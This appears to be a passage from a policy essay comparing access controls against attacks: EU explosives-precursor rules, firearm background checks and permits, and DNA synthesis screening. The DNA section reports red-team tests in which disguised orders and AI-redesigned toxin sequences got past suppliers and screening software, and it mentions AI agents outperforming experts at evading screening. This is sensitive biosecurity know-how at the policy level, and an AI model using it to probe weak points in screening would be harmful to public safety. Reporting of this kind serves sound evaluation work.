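| Restricted chemical, up to the limit | May buy | May buy | Yes |
| Restricted chemical, in the licensing range | Needs a licence, where the country issues them | Must show a professional need | Yes |
| Restricted chemical, above that range or with no range | May not buy | Must show a professional need | Yes |
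| Chemical on the watch list | May buy | May buy | Yes |
| Unlisted chemical | May buy | May buy | No |

Online marketplaces have lighter duties because they bring buyers and sellers together without selling the chemicals themselves. They don't have to check each customer's licence, but they must tell sellers about the rules and help them comply, for example by offering a tool for verifying licences. They also have the same duty as shops to detect and report suspicious purchases. A marketplace with reasonable detection procedures is not liable under the regulation for transactions those procedures miss, because the European Union did not want this duty to require monitoring everything on a site.

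### Reports of suspicious purchases

Sellers must report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, even if the customer left without buying anything. Each country must run a contact point that takes reports day and night. Sellers must consider all the circumstances, and the regulation lists some warning signs, such as a customer who cannot plausibly explain what the chemical is for or who wants an unusual amount. Businesses must also report significant thefts and losses within 24 hours of discovering them.

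A seller who suspects a business customer must report the purchase but may choose whether to refuse it. Kraakman calls the first role "whistleblower" and the second "bouncer". Leaving refusal optional makes some sense if the police can respond quickly, since they can investigate a suspect who might go to another shop if refused. If they respond slowly, the suspect may already have the chemical.

Reporting also covers products that are too common to restrict, but it produces many false alarms because so few customers are dangerous. Suppose the invented chemical from the previous section has a million buyers, one of them malicious. If sellers report one honest customer in 1,000 and have an even chance of reporting the malicious one, the police receive about 2,000 reports of honest people for every report of an attacker. They can't put all of those people under surveillance, but they can run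 quick checks and look for names that come up more than once. Sellers know only about their own sales, so a national contact point may notice patterns that they would miss.

The regulation also forbids private individuals to possess restricted chemicals above the limit without a licence. If a report leads the police to someone who has them, officers can act without proving that the person was planning an attack.

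### How well the European rules work

The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026, but work on a revision began earlier. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks the revision, records a call for evidence in July 2024 and a public consultation from March to June 2025. The Commission said it wanted to fix shortcomings identified by the evaluation and might extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals that attackers could use. In its consultation notice, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it asked how serious the threat from alternative precursors was and how to control them.

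The European Commission said in its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda that it was still reviewing the regulation. It does not appear to have published the evaluation or proposed an amendment since, so the 2019 rules still apply.

Without the evaluation, it is hard to say how well shops carry out the checks. Governments must send the Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, licences and inspections, but these are difficult to interpret. A rise in reports could mean that more people are trying to buy chemicals for bombs, that staff have become more alert, or that they have begun to report harmless customers. Test purchases, in which inspectors pose as customers, would show more directly how often shops sell to people they should turn away. The regulation doesn't require them, and there seem to be no published results covering the whole EU.

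The restricted list is also hard to keep up to date. According to the preamble, criminals can rapidly change which chemicals they use. The Commission can change concentration limits and add chemicals to the watch list fairly quickly, with an urgent procedure for sudden threats, but adding a chemical to the restricted list takes a new law. In the meantime, a national government can restrict the chemical on its own territory, although the Commission may order it to stop if it finds the measure unjustified. These national restrictions bring back some of the differences between countries that the 2019 regulation was meant to remove.

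### The United States

American federal law has focused on explosives rather than their precursors. A 1970 law required licences to make, import or deal in explosives across state lines, and a 2002 law extended the permit system to people who bought explosives within their own state. In the late 1990s, the National Academies described the government's list of explosive materials as "quite comprehensive" but noted that it left out pure ammonium nitrate and precursors that are not themselves explosive.

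On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh detonated a truck bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. The bomb contained thousands of pounds of precursor chemicals, mainly ammonium nitrate fertiliser that his accomplice Terry Nichols had bought from a farm supplier in Kansas. Federal law did not require the supplier to check the buyer's identity.

Congress did not pass a law on ammonium nitrate until 2007. The law required the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers and check their names against the government's terrorist watchlist, and it required sellers to keep sales records. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them, so the checks never came into force. Congress had moved faster on methamphetamine. By 2007, federal law already limited retail sales of the cold medicines used to make it.

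A separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to protect them against theft and attack. A 2014 report by GAO, the congressional audit office, covered the thresholds above which sites had to declare ammonium nitrate under it. The programme could make a warehouse harder to rob, but it did not check ordinary retail customers. Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023 and had not restored it two years later.

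The National Academies' 2018 report considered how the United States might close the gap at the retail end. It identified ten chemicals as the highest priority and compared several ways to handle sales to non-business buyers: ban them, require a licence, have sellers record each purchase in a registry, or rely on better voluntary measures by shops. The committee did not pick one, but called for a fuller analysis of costs and benefits and more attention to retail and online sales. An archived government page, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)*, presented the study as research into "possible paths forward". The United States has not since introduced a national system of checks on buyers.

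The EU has in effect combined the first two options by banning some chemicals and requiring licences for others. The United States still licenses finished explosives, but private customers can buy many of the precursors without a federal check.

### The 2011 attacks in Norway

Sellers who deal mainly with professionals can still supply an attacker, as happened in Norway. On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik set off a van bomb outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people. He then killed another 69 at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. To prepare the bomb, he had registered a farming business, rented a farm and ordered fertiliser from an agricultural supplier, so the purchase looked like an ordinary farm order.

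Through an international customs project, the Norwegian authorities had also received the names of people who had ordered chemicals from a supplier in Poland. Breivik was on the list because of a small purchase. Customs passed the names to the police security service in late 2010, but the service did not follow up the lead before the attack.

The government-appointed Gjørv Commission concluded in 2012 that the security service could have got on Breivik's trail with better working methods and a broader focus, but it did not have grounds to say that the service would then have prevented the attacks. It did conclude that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out physical security measures they had already approved, including closing the street outside the offices to traffic.

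Neither EU regulation existed in 2011. Under the 2019 rules, the supplier would have had to ask Breivik for his identity, business details and intended use, all of which he could have given. The regulation counts part-time farming as a professional activity, whatever the size of the farm, because lawmakers did not want to cut off people with smallholdings. The sale would probably have gone ahead unless the order looked odd for that farm and made the supplier suspicious.

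The rules might have helped more by bringing clues together. A reported purchase from abroad, a new farm business and a large fertiliser order would have looked more worrying together than separately. But the Norwegian police already had the customs list and didn't use it, so requiring shops to send more reports would not have been enough unless someone also had the time and authority to check the names.

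### What a product list can catch

A list of restricted chemicals is most useful against a shop customer who cannot show a business need and needs a chemical at a strength the public seldom uses. The EU rules require the shop to refuse the sale. This inconveniences honest customers little if a weaker product works nearly as well.

A list of controlled chemicals is much less effective against an attacker with a convincing professional reason to buy them, as in Norway. A stricter test for businesses might be more likely to catch such a person, but it would also apply to every small farm and workshop. Even a perfect list would not stop attackers from switching to knives and vehicles, which the Commission's 2026 agenda mentions as cheap and simple means of attack.

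## Control by buyer: firearms

Firearms are the most familiar example of control by buyer. A shop may be allowed to sell a rifle to one customer but not to another.

Governments check gun buyers in two main ways. In a record check, the seller submits the buyer's details at the time of sale, and officials search for anything that disqualifies the buyer. In a permit system, the buyer applies to an authority before going to the shop and cannot buy a gun until the authority approves, however long that takes. This gives officials time to find information that isn't in databases, for example by interviewing the applicant or asking a doctor. United States federal law relies mainly on record checks, while Britain, Australia and some American states require permits.

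### How the American system developed

Congress began with the weapons that gangsters had made notorious. The National Firearms Act of 1934 put a $200 tax on each transfer of a machine gun, a silencer, or a short-barrelled rifle or shotgun, and required owners to register them. The tax was roughly the price of a new machine gun at the time. An early draft also covered pistols, which criminals used far more often, but Congress removed them.

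Congress has since cut the tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns to zero from January 2026, but kept the registration requirement. Shooting Wire (2026) reported 185,744 background checks under the 1934 act in August 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. *ATF Director Courts the Firearms Industry in Series of Interviews* (Fedeli, 2026) reported that the head of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had defended a policy of "nonenforcement" of the act.

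A 1938 law required anyone who dealt in guns across state lines to hold a federal licence and keep records of their customers. It also barred dealers from selling to some convicted criminals, but gave them no way to find out which customers had been convicted.

The Gun Control Act of 1968 followed the murders of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy. It banned most mail-order sales across state lines, which Lee Harvey Oswald had used to buy the rifle that killed President John F. Kennedy. It also widened the list of prohibited buyers to include anyone with a felony conviction, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people with certain histories of mental illness. Congress later added domestic abusers. Buyers had to sign a form declaring that they were not prohibited, but dealers generally could not check. For 25 years after the Act passed, the main safeguard was the threat of punishing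 buyers after they had lied.

The Brady Act of 1993 turned this prohibition into an access control. From 1994, handgun buyers in many states had to wait up to five days while local police checked their records. On 30 November 1998, the FBI's computerised National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) replaced the wait and extended the check to rifles and shotguns.

### One purchase, step by step

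To buy a rifle from a licensed dealer, a customer shows identification and fills in ATF Form 4473. The form includes questions about convictions, pending charges, drug use and whether the customer is the actual buyer. A false answer can be a crime.

The dealer then contacts NICS, or a state agency that uses it. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *McRorey v. Garland* (5th Cir. 2024), the system searches three databases: one of national criminal justice records such as warrants, one of state and federal criminal histories, and one of people whom agencies have reported as prohibited for other reasons.

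The dealer gets one of three responses. "Proceed" allows the sale and "Denied" forbids it. "Delayed" means that an examiner needs more time, perhaps because a record shows an arrest but not whether a court convicted the person. The dealer must then wait, but may hand over the gun if three business days pass without an answer. Some chains, including Walmart, wait for approval anyway.

A 2022 law requires NICS to also contact state juvenile and mental health record-keepers and the local police when a buyer is under 21. If these enquiries turn up something to investigate, the wait can last up to ten business days. The extra enquiries had led to more than 200 denials by the time of the court's ruling.

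The three-day rule protects honest buyers from slow record-keeping, but it lets some prohibited buyers through. In April 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina and got a "Delayed" response. He had admitted to possessing drugs, which should have disqualified him, but the examiner did not find the police report in time. The dealer sold him the gun, and two months later he used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston.

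When the FBI learns after a sale that the buyer was prohibited from having a gun, it asks ATF to recover the weapon. The FBI made about 4,000 such requests in a year, according to Security Magazine. In a sample of 125 transactions from 2008 to 2014, ATF recovered 116 of the guns, but an earlier inspection found that agents had often not treated recovery as urgent.

### How many people the check stops

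NICS processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from a record 39.3 million in 2020, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). Checks outnumber sales because states also use the system to vet applicants for concealed-carry permits and to recheck permit holders, according to SGB Online. In August 2026, the FBI counted 1.92 million checks, but the gun industry's trade association put the total at 1.12 million after removing those related to permits.

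The latest full count of denials is for 2021. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025) found that federal, state and local agencies received about 22.4 million applications that year and denied about 371,000 of them, or 1.7 percent. The Office of Justice Programs gives a similar rate, 1.5 percent, for 1994 to 2017.

In 2017, state agencies denied 3.0 percent of applications for purchase permits and 1.4 percent of instant checks. Permit offices may search more thoroughly, but the figures come from different states with different laws and applicants, so the gap is weak evidence that permit checks identify dangerous buyers more often than instant checks do.

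Denials are also a poor measure of prevented crimes. Some of the people refused would never have hurt anyone, and some get a gun elsewhere. But the count leaves out people who never try to buy from a dealer because they expect to fail the check. A record check also cannot identify someone planning a first offence.

### Why so few denials lead to prosecution

A prohibited person who lies on the form has usually committed a crime and left a signed record of it. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018) followed what happened to such people in fiscal 2017:

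| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Federal checks | 8,606,286 |
| Denials | 112,090 |
| Cases ATF sent to field offices for investigation | 12,710 |
| Federal prosecutions by June 2018 | 12 |

That is about one prosecution for every 9,300 denials. The maximum federal sentence for lying to a dealer to obtain a gun is ten years. Even if everyone prosecuted had received it, the expected penalty would have been about nine hours in prison per denied buyer. Later prosecutions and state cases would raise that figure somewhat, but it would still hardly deter anyone who knew the odds.

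Federal prosecutors told GAO that cases against people who lie on gun background checks take a lot of work and may do less for public safety than other gun cases. State prosecutors said it is hard to prove that people knew the law barred them from buying. According to an official report quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Prosecutions for Lying on Gun Background Checks Fall to New Low*, the Justice Department gave priority to cases in which a prohibited person had obtained a gun. In one Fifth Circuit case, a buyer under indictment for burglary answered "No" to the question about pending charges and bought a pistol.

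Federal prosecutions were always rare. NRA-ILA (2016), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites an inspector general's finding that federal prosecutors considered 166 people for prosecution in fiscal 2003 and an average of 32 a year from 2008 to 2015. But authorities could pursue more cases if they chose. GAO found three states that investigated a high proportion of denials, and one of them reported about 1,900 referrals for prosecution and 470 convictions in 2017.

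The check therefore works almost entirely by blocking sales. This supports the argument for access control in one respect, since the check can stop a sale even when the threat of punishment is negligible. But a denied buyer usually goes free and can look for another seller, so the refusal is much less effective if other sellers don't check. To make more use of denials as warnings, Congress has required the FBI since 2022 to tell state or local police about a denial within 24 hours, much as European shops must report suspicious purchases of chemicals.

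### Private sales and straw purchases

Federal law requires a background check only when the seller is a licensed dealer. Someone who occasionally sells a gun from a personal collection to a resident of the same state needs no licence and does not have to run a check. It is a crime to sell a gun to anyone the seller knows, or has reason to believe, is prohibited from having one, but a seller who asks no questions may have no reason to believe it. About 20 states have extended checks to at least some private sales.

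In a straw purchase, someone with a clean record buys a gun on behalf of someone else. The database search cannot detect this because it covers only the person at the counter. In 2022, Congress created a specific federal offence for straw purchases, with a sentence of up to 15 years. But an alert dealer often has the best chance of stopping one, because the dealer may notice that a companion is choosing the gun or paying for it.

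This helps to explain an unusual dispute in 2026, when ATF proposed letting customers buy guns and complete their background checks entirely online. *ATF's Skip-the-Counter Sales Proposal Divides Gun Industry* (Lickenbrock, 2026) reports that hundreds of dealers objected and that their trade association was "overwhelmingly opposed", partly because of the risk to public safety when buyer and seller never meet. Local shops could also lose customers to distant online sellers, so safety may not have been the dealers' only concern.

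The government controls dealers mainly through the threat of revoking their licences. ATF carried out 8,472 inspections in fiscal 2025. It found no violations in just over half of them and recommended revoking 83 licences. Inspectors also recorded 23,415 instances in which a dealer failed to obtain a properly completed Form 4473.

### Guns assembled at home

Federal law lets people make guns for their own use without a background check or a serial number. This mattered little when making a good gun took a skilled machinist, but then companies began to sell kits of parts, and 3D printers made some parts easy to produce at home. The law treats a finished frame or receiver (the main structure that holds the firing mechanism) as a firearm, so companies sold nearly complete frames and left the customer to drill a few holes.

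Police recovered about 45,240 suspected home-made guns from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021. Most had no serial number, which investigators usually use to trace a gun to the dealer's record of its sale.

In 2022, ATF issued a rule that treats a kit as a firearm if the customer can "readily" complete it, and treats some unfinished frames as frames. Companies that sold these products then had to get licences, mark the products with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. Gun makers and others sued, arguing that the Gun Control Act did not authorise the rule.

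The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains the reasoning. The act covers any weapon that someone can readily convert to fire, and expressly includes starter guns, which make a noise but cannot shoot a bullet without some work. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found that some kits take no more time and effort to complete than a starter gun takes to convert. He added that people use words like "weapon" for unfinished objects whose purpose is obvious. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a kit is not a weapon, and that Congress included convertible weapons in the definition of a firearm but not convertible frames.

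The decision was narrow. The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid in every application, so they lost once the Court found that the rule lawfully covered at least some kits. The Court did not decide whether the act covers any particular product, and it did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

That question came up in August 2026, when Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held key parts of the rule unconstitutional. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) describes two grounds. ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise and cost, to decide whether a product is close enough to complete, and O'Connor found this test too vague for people to know when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. He also found no historical tradition of restricting the parts people need to make their own guns.

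The ruling blocks enforcement of those parts of the rule only against the company Defense Distributed and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. So people may be able to gain the ruling's protection by joining the group. Even without the ruling, the rule would apply only to businesses that sell parts. Someone who downloads a design and prints a frame from ordinary plastic doesn't deal with any seller who could run a check.

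### Permits in Britain and Australia

In Britain, anyone who wants a rifle needs a certificate from the police. Applicants must show a good reason, such as hunting or target shooting, and the police check criminal and medical records and usually visit the applicant's home. The rules for shotguns are somewhat looser. Britain combines this control by buyer with control by product. Parliament banned almost all private handguns in 1997, after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane.

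Australia adopted a similar combination in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The states agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and to require a licence, registration and a separate permit for each gun.

| | US federal check | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the buyer? | FBI or a state agency | Police | State or territory authorities, usually police |
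| Must the buyer give a reason? | No | Yes, for a rifle | Yes, and self-defence does not count |
| What if officials reach no decision? | The dealer may usually sell after three business days | No sale | No sale |
| Do officials register ordinary guns? | No | Yes | Yes |

Permit systems depend on the judgment of the officials who run them. In 2021, police in Plymouth, England, returned a shotgun they had taken from a man after he assaulted two teenagers. The next month, he killed five people with it. Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed Oslo in 2011, obtained his rifle and pistol legally under Norway's permit system by presenting himself as a hunter and joining a pistol club.

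On 14 December 2025, a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had a valid licence and six registered guns. Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into the son's associates in 2019, but a licence concerns the applicant, not everyone who might get hold of the guns.

Within two weeks, New South Wales passed a law that limits most owners to four guns, with up to ten for farmers and some sport shooters, and shortens licences from five years to two. In January 2026, the federal parliament approved a national gun buyback and allowed officials to use intelligence information in background checks. More frequent renewals and better information may help officials spot a dangerous owner, and the cap limits how many guns that owner has if officials miss the danger.

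### The constitutional objection

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In a break-even calculation, a large enough benefit can outweigh the burden on honest buyers, but a constitutional right can rule out a measure even when the benefit is larger. Gun-rights advocates object to people having to satisfy the government before exercising such a right, especially when most buyers have done nothing wrong.

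The Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision in 2022 strengthened this objection. The Court struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need to get a permit to carry a handgun in public. It held that when the Second Amendment's text covers a person's conduct, the government must show that a restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Computerised background checks have no close equivalent in the eighteenth century, so the test seemed to threaten them.

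But in a footnote, the Court said it was not casting doubt on "shall-issue" systems, in which officials must approve everyone who meets objective conditions such as passing a background check. It warned only that long waits or very high fees could make such a system unconstitutional. A British-style requirement to give a good reason would probably be struck down in the United States, because it gives officials the kind of discretion the Court rejected.

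In *McRorey*, a case about the longer checks on buyers under 21, the Fifth Circuit relied on the footnote and held that background checks before a sale are presumptively lawful and that a wait of up to ten business days was not abusive. The court also reasoned that "keep and bear" does not on its face include buying, though it accepted that the government could not make buying so hard that the restrictions amounted to a ban.

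In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, applied similar reasoning to Hawaii's permit system in a six-to-five decision. The court upheld a 30-day limit for using a handgun permit and a requirement to bring certain new guns to a police station for inspection, calling these rules "modest, procedural burdens" (Maui Now, *Ninth Circuit upholds Hawaiʻi firearm licensing requirements*, 2026). Edwards (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions*, objects that the majority made gun owners prove that the rules were abusive, when *Bruen* puts the burden of proof on the government. Giffords (2025), a gun control organisation, had argued in a brief that rules on acquiring guns don't automatically trigger the full historical test.

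The Fifth Circuit has since moved towards the objectors. In 2025 it struck down a federal ban on dealers selling handguns to people aged 18 to 20. NRA-ILA (2025) notes that the appeals courts disagree on this question. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Deare*, the case of a man convicted of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence. The panel held that the Second Amendment's text covers the sale of firearms, which the government had conceded, and sent the case back to the trial court. Judge James Ho compared gun dealers to booksellers, whom the First Amendment protects although its text doesn't mention them. The dissenting judge saw the licence requirement as a rule about commerce that did not affect the right to own a gun.

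*Deare* did not strike down the licence requirement. The trial judge had earlier found that the requirement fits the country's historical tradition, and could do so again. But federal law requires licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers, so a final ruling against licensing would threaten the checks as well.

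## Control by content of the order: pathogen DNA

Companies that make DNA to order check what the ordered DNA encodes as well as who placed the order. These checks would achieve little if anyone could buy living pathogens, which governments restricted first.

### From mail-order plague to registered laboratories

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician, ordered plague bacteria from a Maryland supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented and his employer's licence number. The supplier sent him three vials. Its staff became suspicious when he phoned to complain that the delivery was late. Police later found the vials in his car.

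A 1989 law made it a crime to possess germs for use as weapons, but Harris said he wanted the plague for research, and prosecutors could not show that he was planning an attack. He pleaded guilty to fraud for the false order and received 18 months' probation. The supplier had asked for credentials, but no law required it to verify them.

The rules under the 1996 law required laboratories to register before sending or receiving any of the listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to document each transfer. They did not apply to laboratories that only kept their existing stocks. When someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the autumn of 2001, killing five people, the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacteria.

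Congress closed this gap in two steps. In October 2001 it criminalized possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification, even if prosecutors could not prove a plan to use it. It also barred several groups, including felons, fugitives and users of illegal drugs, from having select agents, much as federal law bars them from having guns. A 2002 law then required laboratories to register if they possessed select agents at all, and required the FBI to vet each person with access to them.

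Today Harris would need a registered laboratory and FBI clearance before a supplier could ship him plague bacteria. This vetting is weaker against insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert whom a licensing system would probably have approved.

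### How companies make DNA to order

DNA is a long molecule made from four chemical units, or bases, written A, C, G and T. Their order, called the sequence, carries the instructions for making proteins. Many viruses store their instructions in RNA, a similar molecule. DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids. Biologists measure the length of a single strand in bases or nucleotides, and the length of a double strand in base pairs.

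A DNA synthesis machine reads a sequence from a file and adds one base at a time to make short strands called oligonucleotides, which companies can join into whole genes. A customer typically uploads a sequence to a company's website and receives the DNA by post. Researchers use the DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and crops. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe synthesis as the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule, which makes it a natural place for a safeguard.

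In 2002, three scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported making poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA they had ordered commercially. The virus paralysed or killed mice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, explain why this changed the debate. Scientists had made infectious poliovirus from DNA two decades earlier, but they had started with material from the real virus, which the Stony Brook team did not need. A government could lock up every vial of a virus and still not stop a skilled person from building it, so attention turned to the companies that sold DNA.

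Experts disagree about how many people have that skill. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at relevant laboratory tasks. According to a later analysis they also cite, such studies understate the danger. Meanwhile, scientists have made viruses that are harder to synthesise. In 2018 Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a genome so large that many experts had thought synthesising it infeasible.

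### Voluntary screening

A few companies were already screening orders in the early 2000s. In 2004, Congress gave them another reason to be careful by making the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law covered any virus with more than 85 percent of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. Companies worried that they might abet a serious crime by filling an innocent order.

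In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company to order 78 base pairs of smallpox DNA, which were delivered to a house in London. The virus's full genome has about 185,000 base pairs, and the reporter had consulted scientists to make sure the fragment posed as little danger as possible. But the purchase showed that suppliers did not check orders consistently.

Companies then argued about how thorough the checks should be. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more pathogen DNA, and they withdrew the plan after criticism. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol requires an expert to review possible matches.

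The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes as the first from any national government. A 2015 report found that most suppliers were following it. They had a commercial reason to do so, because an attack with mail-order DNA could ruin the industry. Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to act therefore did not seem to hold for most suppliers, but a would-be attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders.

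### How a supplier screens an order

The supplier first checks who the customer is. Under the IGSC protocol, it collects the institution's name, a shipping address and contact details, and compares the customer's name with government lists of people it may not supply. Staff also look for warning signs, such as an odd method of payment or a project that doesn't fit the customer's job.

Software then compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks the order in short sections so that a dangerous stretch shows up inside a long harmless one. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares them with known proteins. The 2010 guidance recommended a "best match" test, which flags a section if it resembles a regulated organism or toxin more closely than anything unregulated.

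If the software finds nothing and the customer seems genuine, the company makes the DNA. Otherwise, an expert decides whether to accept the order, investigate the customer further or reject it. The customer may have to explain what the DNA is for and show that their institution does that kind of research. An order that is routine for a vaccine laboratory could therefore be rejected if it came from an unknown customer with a home address.

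If the company cannot resolve its doubts, it refuses the order and contacts the FBI. Reporting can be awkward for IGSC members, because customers expect companies to protect their research secrets. Members keep their screening records for at least eight years.

### False alarms and cost

Screening produces many false alarms because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones, and because legitimate researchers order pathogen DNA to study disease. Short strands are especially hard to screen because they are more likely to match a dangerous sequence by chance. The 2023 US guidance nevertheless reduced the shortest sequence that suppliers should be able to recognise from 200 bases to 50, because methods for assembling short pieces had improved.

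The expensive part of screening is expert review. Suppose a company fills 200,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 percent of them, and an expert spends an hour on each flagged order. The reviews take 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. If checking shorter sections of DNA doubles the number of flagged orders, the company needs a second expert. If the price of DNA then halves, the reviews take up four times as large a share of the company's revenue as before. Companies told the US government in 2020 that screening costs were rising as a share of the price of short strands, and that too few people had the expertise to review the results.

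A narrower definition of dangerous DNA would reduce false alarms. In its draft of the 2024 screening framework, the government covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. After complaints, it limited the final version to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This avoids flagging customers who order a pathogen's routine genes, but it relies on biologists knowing what each gene does. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous.

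A full public list of sequences of concern could also guide attackers, so SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT, encrypts both the list and the customer's order before comparing them. The non-profit IBBIS offers another free program, which is open source. These tools make it cheaper for small companies to check sequences, but someone still has to assess the customers.

### Two tests of screening

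In 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and two co-authors reported a test of 38 DNA suppliers. They ordered gene-length fragments from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, a select agent. According to Epstein and colleagues, 36 of the 38 companies were willing to supply the fragments, and 12 of the companies were IGSC members. The researchers had disguised the orders, so they were testing how well screening resists evasion. Suppliers might do much better with an undisguised order.

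The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. A stranger might have had more trouble getting the orders filled. But the protocol tells members to ask even reputable customers how they will use sequences from a select agent. If the companies followed the protocol and still did not recognise what they were selling, the protocol had a gap.

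The other test examined software instead of companies. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, some of whom worked for DNA manufacturers and screening companies, used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins. They produced more than 70,000 variants on a computer and ran the DNA sequences for them through four screening programs. Many variants got past some of the programs. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second test the patched programs missed about 3 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

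Nobody made these proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful. It does show that developers can quickly fix a weakness once somebody finds it. They will probably have to keep doing so. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included evading DNA screening.

The two results are not directly comparable, because the 36 out of 38 refers to companies that received a real order, while the 3 percent refers to sequences that software missed. A company could install the patched software and still fail to check a customer properly. In another study, Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies in the industry, found that their screening varied in sensitivity, and blamed a lack of standardised oversight.

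*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to prevent attackers from working out which suppliers are lax.

Reporting would matter even if suppliers met the 90 percent target. Suppose one supplier in ten would miss a particular dangerous order. If refusals have no further consequences, a buyer who picks suppliers at random has a 10 percent chance of success with one attempt and about a 27 percent chance with three. But if suppliers report every dangerous order they recognise, the first attempt has a 90 percent chance of giving the FBI a lead.

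### American rules since 2024

The US government first made screening a condition of research funding in 2024. Under its framework, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared that they followed the screening rules. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start date. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

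They took 18 months. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. The table shows how the federal rules have changed.

| | Legal force | Shortest sequence | What counts as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | 200 base pairs | Sequences from regulated organisms and toxins |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | 50 nucleotides | Also harmful sequences from unregulated organisms |
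| 2024 framework | Condition of federal funding; suppliers vouch for themselves | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Harmful sequences from regulated organisms, then others |
| 2026 policy | Condition of federal funding; government verifies screening | 50 nucleotides | A list that NIST maintains |

The main change in 2026 is that suppliers' own assurances are no longer enough. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must check each customer's identity, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

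NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose federal funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

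The policy does not apply to privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens. A supplier that sells both to these buyers and to those the policy covers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI adds that a future administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on available funding.

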